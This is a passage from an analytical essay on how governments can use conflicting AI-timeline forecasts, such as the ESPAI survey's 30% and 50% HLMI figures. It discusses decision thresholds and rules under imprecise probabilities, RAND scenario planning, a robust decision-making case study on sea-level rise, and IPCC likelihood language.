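Two experts who really disagreed, one at 30% and the other at 50%, would produce the same figures. The extremized forecast happens to equal the fixed-years group's answer, but the calculation is no evidence that the fixed-years form is better.

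If AI Impacts had used only one form, its survey would have given a chance of either 50% or 30%, depending on the form. Extremizing by squaring the odds leaves 50% unchanged but turns 30% into 16%, so the gap between the two possible surveys grows from 20 points to 34. On the log-odds scale, an exponent of *a* always multiplies the gap by *a*. In percentage points the gap can shrink near the ends of the scale, but the ratio still grows. At ten years, the two forms imply chances of 10% and 23%. Squaring the odds turns these into 1.2% and 8.2%, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 7 but makes one chance nearly seven times the other.

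Weighting forecasters by performance would not help. The forms were assigned at random, so good forecasters received both, and the weighted average would mix the forms in about the same proportions as before. An analyst could instead compare the forms' scores on resolved questions, but results from the 2016 milestones do not yet show which form scores better.

Coherence weights can't account for the framing effect in ESPAI either, because nobody answered both forms of the question. They could if AI Impacts asked each researcher both ways, several weeks apart. Researchers whose two answers agreed would get more weight, and the combined forecast would depend less on the form of the question. Nobody has tested whether people who answer consistently are more accurate in forecasts this far ahead.

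## How policy should treat forecasts that contradict each other

Many government decisions would be the same whether HLMI had a 30% or a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. So before choosing between the two forecasts or combining them, it makes sense to check whether the difference would change the decision.

Suppose a program costs C and prevents a loss of L, but only if HLMI arrives within 20 years. If the chance of HLMI arriving by then is p, the program saves pL on average, so it is worth its cost only if p is above C/L. The table applies this threshold to four programs that would each prevent a loss of $10 billion. The last three columns use median answers from 2023, which were 30% and 50% for HLMI from the two question forms and 2% for FAOL from the fixed-years form.

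| Cost | Threshold | Worth it at 30%? | At 50%? | At 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| $4.5 billion | 45% | No | Yes | No |
| $6 billion | 60% | No | No | No |

The two HLMI answers lead to different decisions only when the threshold is between 30% and 50%. Including FAOL's 2% widens that range to 2–50%, which also covers the $1 billion program's threshold. So it matters a great deal which event would cause the loss. If the loss came from mass unemployment, neither HLMI nor FAOL would be quite the right event, because both describe what machines could do, and people lose their jobs only when employers use the machines.

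A wrong decision costs little when the right probability is near the threshold. If that probability is 50% and a government turns down the $4.5 billion program because it believes 30%, it loses $0.5 billion on average. The 20-point gap can cost at most 20% of the loss at stake, or $2 billion here, when the threshold is exactly at one end of the band.

Using both forecasts at once can be worse than using the wrong one. Suppose the technology ministry believes the 50% figure and buys the $4.5 billion program. The treasury has counted on tax revenue from HLMI and would lose $10 billion if HLMI did not arrive. The treasury believes the 30% figure, which implies a 70% chance of that loss, so it pays $6.5 billion for protection. Only one of the two losses can happen, so the government spends $11 billion to avoid losing $10 billion.

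Some programs are useful even if HLMI never comes. If the side benefits are worth B, the threshold falls to (C − B)/L. With $2 billion of side benefits, the $4.5 billion program would be worth funding at only a 25% chance of HLMI, and the answers to both forms of the question would justify it. If the side benefits cover the whole cost, the program is worth funding whatever the forecast.

### One decision under four rules

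When a program falls in the disputed band, the government needs a rule for deciding. The rules differ most clearly when a compromise is also available, so suppose a small program costs $1.2 billion and prevents a quarter of the $10 billion loss. The table shows average total costs in billions of dollars, including any loss the program fails to prevent. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option at the same probability, and the last column shows the largest regret for any probability between 30% and 50%.

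| Option | At 30% | At 40% | At 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Small program | 3.45 | 4.2 | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Full program | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The usual rule is to pick one probability and choose the option with the lowest average cost. Linear pooling gives 40%, so the government should do nothing. This rule always produces an answer, but the answer may depend on the pooling weights. If the fixed-probabilities answers had more than three quarters of the weight, the pooled figure would pass 45% and the full program would be best. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, makes the same objection with a coin that has somewhere between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads. He compares six bets on it, and the best one changes at 40% and again at about 67%, so the choice of a single probability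 from that range largely determines the choice of bet.

A more cautious government could compare what each option costs at its worst probability and choose the cheapest. It would buy the full program, which never costs more than $4.5 billion, and would overspend by $1.5 billion on average if 30% was right. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) repeats the common criticism that this rule is too conservative. The rule also uses only the bad end of the range, so adding FAOL's 2%, or a thousand more researchers who all answered 0%, wouldn't change the decision. If each ministry applies the rule to its own budget, the technology ministry will plan for 50% and the treasury for 30%, and the government will again pay $11 billion to avoid losing $10 billion. The government can prevent this by judging both purchases together.

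Minimizing the largest regret leads to the small program, which is never more than $0.45 billion worse than the best choice. This result depends on the list of options and on both ends of the range. Without the small program, the rule would favor doing nothing. When the only choice is whether to buy one program, the rule always gives the same result as using the midpoint of the range. If the range runs from a to b, the largest regret is C − aL for buying and bL − C for not buying, and the first is smaller when C/L is below (a + b)/2. Including FAOL's 2% in the range would also lead to doing nothing, because even $1.2 billion is mostly wasted if HLMI is that unlikely.

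The fourth rule, which Isaac Levi proposed, permits any option that is best at some probability in the range. It allows the government to do nothing or buy the full program, but not to buy the small program, because doing nothing is cheaper than the small program below 48% and the full program is cheaper than it above 44%. A looser version, called maximality, rejects an option only if a single other option beats it at every probability in the range, so it would allow all three.

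Troffaes points out that these permissive rules leave fewer options as the evidence improves, while the worst-case rule usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance. In his example, the worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, although at every probability in the range some other bet pays more on average. But a permissive rule still leaves someone to choose among the remaining options, so a government could start the full program one year, cancel it the next, and waste the money without breaking the rule.

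The pooled probability seems the best default when a government can absorb the possible loss, because governments make many such decisions and average results matter most. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when a loss would be irreversible, since better results elsewhere can't make up for it. In both cases, an adviser could begin by telling ministers which options the range of forecasts permits, so that they know when the forecasts don't determine the choice.

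### Planning for several futures

Perhaps governments should plan around scenarios rather than dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, recommends using forecasts to build these scenarios. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and RAND thinks governments should prepare for early AGI the same way.

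RAND sorts policies by how much they depend on timing. Some are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who understand AI, learning to test AI systems and setting up forums for international coordination. These programs have large side benefits. Other policies, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if AGI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

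A government can act when a particular event happens instead of on a set date. RAND suggests that governments take security measures when an AI system first demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the system is not yet on sale. They can adjust help for workers as layoffs and wages change, but they have to set up unemployment insurance and retraining programs beforehand because these take years. Support for research should continue regardless. RAND also says planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far off if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

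RAND doesn't want AI milestones to automatically trigger a policy response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and none of these achievements changed policy much on its own. People argue about what a milestone means when it happens, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

The obvious weakness of this plan is that it takes time, and RAND accepts that many of its preparations would not be ready on the shortest credible forecasts. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. But preparing too hard for such an early arrival also does harm. RAND mentions rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and the research those rules prevent, which nobody can count.

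### Testing a plan against 500 futures

Robert Lempert, also of RAND, uses a more formal method called robust decision making. He starts with a proposed plan, tests it in many possible futures, and looks for the conditions in which it fails, whereas analysts normally agree on probabilities first and then rank the options. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

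*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* shows how this works. The Port of Los Angeles could strengthen a container terminal against extreme flooding during its next upgrade, adding 1% to the upgrade's cost, or leave this until later. Lempert and three colleagues helped it decide in four steps.

1. They chose 500 combinations of assumptions about the sea level, storm surges and the management of the terminal. Strengthening it early paid for itself in 173 of them.
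2. They looked for what those 173 had in common and found three conditions: the sea rises by about two meters by 2100, surges become noticeably larger, and the terminal stays in use for more than 50 years. Of the 113 combinations that met all three conditions, early strengthening paid off in 109.
3. They calculated how likely this scenario would have to be for early strengthening to be worthwhile, and got at least 7%.
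4. They compared the 7% with the evidence. Two scientific assessments implied a chance of 14% to 16% for the rise in sea level. The other two conditions would then each need a chance of about 67%. But the port's terminals had never lasted that long, and the increase in surges was at the high end of what scientists expected.

The port could therefore reasonably wait. The researchers also did a conventional analysis, using one probability distribution for everything, and it led to the same advice. The 2012 version of the study had covered four facilities and found only one where early strengthening deserved serious consideration.

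The method's main advantage is that people can stop arguing about differences that don't affect the decision. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends starting from the whole range of people's views and identifying which disagreements would change the ranking of the options. If the $4.5 billion program were the only one available, a minister who gave HLMI a 10% chance and another who gave it 25% could agree at once to turn it down.

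### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar events in the past, as car insurers do. She can calculate the probability from a reliable theory, which astronomers combine with past observations to estimate the risk from asteroids. Or she can ask people to trust her judgment because of her record. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory.

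A forecaster's good record is little help in judging their forecasts of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate small risks without it showing in their scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

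They also argue that when a government restricts what people can do, for example by stopping companies from releasing open AI models, it owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's unexplained guess isn't enough.

These arguments apply only partly to HLMI. The problem with tiny probabilities hardly arises when the answers are 30% and 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, especially for lower-stakes decisions such as preparing for economic disruption, as long as people can check whether the milestone has happened. The milestone also has to be meaningful. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it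 gives governments very little information. HLMI would matter enormously, but its arrival would be very hard to verify.

They are harsher about surveys, and think policymakers should ignore any that only collect researchers' numbers and publish the combined result. That seems too strong for ESPAI. AI Impacts publishes its questions and methods, and changes between rounds are informative even if the forecasts themselves are doubtful. But a government that imposed heavy burdens on people because of ESPAI's median would have trouble explaining why, because a median doesn't include the respondents' reasons.

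### Doing nothing is also a bet

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the existential risk from AI turned out to be negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. One reader of their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk turned out to be high. If nobody knows the probability, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

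Likewise, a government that turns down the $4.5 billion program because all the forecasts are unreliable makes the same decision it would make if it believed the chance of HLMI was below 45%.

Scenario planning also relies on judgments about probability. RAND tells planners to choose plausible scenarios, and leaving out the implausible ones requires such a judgment, even if nobody writes it down. The port study used probabilities openly in its fourth step, but its third step also depended on them. The 7% threshold was calculated by treating all the combinations within the scenario as equally likely, and doing the same for those outside it. The study notes that the threshold would be higher if the most extreme combinations were less likely than the rest.

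Waiting for a trigger is a bet as well. Suppose the government decides to buy the full program only if AI starts doing half of all AI research. Assume that HLMI has a 40% chance of arriving within 20 years and can't arrive before this trigger, and that the trigger has a 50% chance of happening in that time. If s is the chance that the program is then ready before HLMI arrives, the average cost in billions of dollars is

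0.5 × 4.5 + 0.4 × (1 − s) × 10

Doing nothing costs 4.0 and buying the program immediately costs 4.5, so waiting for the trigger is the best plan if s is above about 56%. With s at 90%, waiting would cost 2.65. If AI that does half of AI research could produce HLMI within a year or two, and the program takes five years to build, s would be close to zero and waiting would be the worst of the three plans. The trigger can save a lot of money, but the government needs to estimate s as well as p to use it.

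Still, critics of forecasting are right that it's much easier to judge whether a chance is above or below 45% than to say exactly what it is, and that for most programs a government needs only the easier judgment. They are also right that many forecasts answer the wrong question. Another reader of the essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what difference a policy would make. The chance of dying from an asteroid may be tiny because people would probably deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection program. RAND recommends asking forecasters how their dates would change under different policies. ESPAI's HLMI dates assume no major disruption to science, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if governments intervened.

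Writing the probabilities down at least lets people check them later, which they can't do if a forecaster only calls a scenario "plausible". *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post by a product manager at Metaculus, makes this argument and presents probabilities as a complement to scenarios.

### How climate scientists report what they don't know

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, rates likelihood separately from confidence, while ESPAI's headline dates don't separate the two. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A forecaster may give both a fair coin and an untested bent coin a 50% chance of heads, but have high confidence only in the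 estimate for the fair coin.

On the IPCC's scale, a 30% chance of HLMI by 2043 would be "unlikely" and a 50% chance would be "about as likely as not", so the answers to two forms of the same question would get different labels. Confidence in both would surely be low.

Sea-level projections are an example of why the distinction is useful. The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave a "likely" range of 0.52 to 0.98 meters for sea-level rise by 2100 with very high emissions. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* reports that the scientists who wrote the sea-level chapter later stressed that there was roughly a one-third chance of a result outside this range. The IPCC also had low confidence in how its models represented the movement of ice sheets. Port planners who took 0.98 meters as the maximum would not have considered a two-meter rise, which could flood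 their terminal.

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC gave a likely range for sea level rise by 2100 of 0.63 to 1.01 meters under very high emissions. That range left out the least understood ice processes, and the IPCC added separately, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two meters. Keeping the two forecasts separate is better than averaging them, because a port authority can plan for two meters if flooding would be disastrous, while somebody building a cheap jetty can ignore that figure.

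The headline date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) leaves out the chance that it arrives much earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but also a 10% chance by 2027, only four years after the survey. The 10% chance may matter more to a government that would suffer badly from an early arrival.

Readers tend to take the IPCC's probability terms as less extreme than intended. In an experiment published in 2009 by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probability they thought each one expressed. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%, even when they could look up the official definitions. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency in 24 countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence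 itself gave the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Anyone who describes HLMI as "unlikely by 2043" should therefore include the 30% too.

### How official reports describe AI forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. It is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may get stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected.

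Bengio and colleagues deal with disagreement about the pace of AI by describing three possibilities. Between now and 2030, progress could slow or stop, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could continue at its current rate. Or it could speed up dramatically, for example if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They call all three plausible and give none of them a probability in their executive summary.

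Listing three possibilities without probabilities shows the disagreement that an average would hide. But readers of the summary can't tell whether dramatic acceleration has a 3% chance or a 40% chance, so they can't decide whether to fund a program that is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. Some will probably give each possibility a third, since people tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see. The 2026 edition did draw on new scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The obvious next step is to give a range of probabilities for each possibility, with a level of confidence.

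RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the ESPAI survey's dates but describes one of the events wrongly. It says full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", whereas the survey told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

ESPAI did not ask its respondents about adoption, so the 69 years between their HLMI and FAOL forecasts are not a prediction of how long the economy will take to adopt the technology. The mistake is easy to make because the otherwise puzzling gap would make sense if HLMI meant that machines could do all the work and FAOL meant that they were actually doing it. A long delay would also be plausible, since RAND cites research showing that factories took two to four decades to get the full benefit of electricity. A labor ministry that misread the forecasts this way could conclude that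 it will have two generations to prepare after HLMI arrives.

RAND also gives two definitions of HLMI. Its summary uses the survey's own, but when it later compares HLMI with the FAOL dates, it uses one from an older survey, in which machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Machines could meet the older definition while still failing at many jobs, so using it also makes the 69-year gap look more reasonable than it is.

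### What to tell policymakers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that every forecast should come with a clear account of how people made it and what evidence they used. For ESPAI's 2023 results, a reasonably complete account fits into one paragraph:

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them, and assuming no major disruption to science. One group gave the chance that this happens within 20 years. Their median answer was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Another group gave the number of years until the chance reaches 50%, and their median answer was 20 years. Other researchers, who had first considered several particular jobs, gave a median chance of 2% that machines will be able to do every occupation within 20 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's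 answers about tasks and averaged the curves with equal weight. The average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

Each of these details can change a decision. A reader without the definitions may make RAND's mistake, and one without both question forms cannot see that programs with thresholds between 30% and 50% are in dispute. The spread shows that a typical researcher would not necessarily endorse the median. A different aggregation rule could give another date from the same answers. The survey year matters because the figures predate three years of fast progress.

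Adamczewski worried that readers who see several numbers will choose the one they like. A report that recommends a program can make this harder by also giving the threshold probability at which its recommendation would change. For the $4.5 billion program, that threshold is 45%. Anyone who quotes the 30% or the 50% then has to explain why it's the better estimate, because readers can see that the decision depends on which one is used. For the $0.1 billion program, the threshold is 1%, so even the 2% for FAOL justifies the program.
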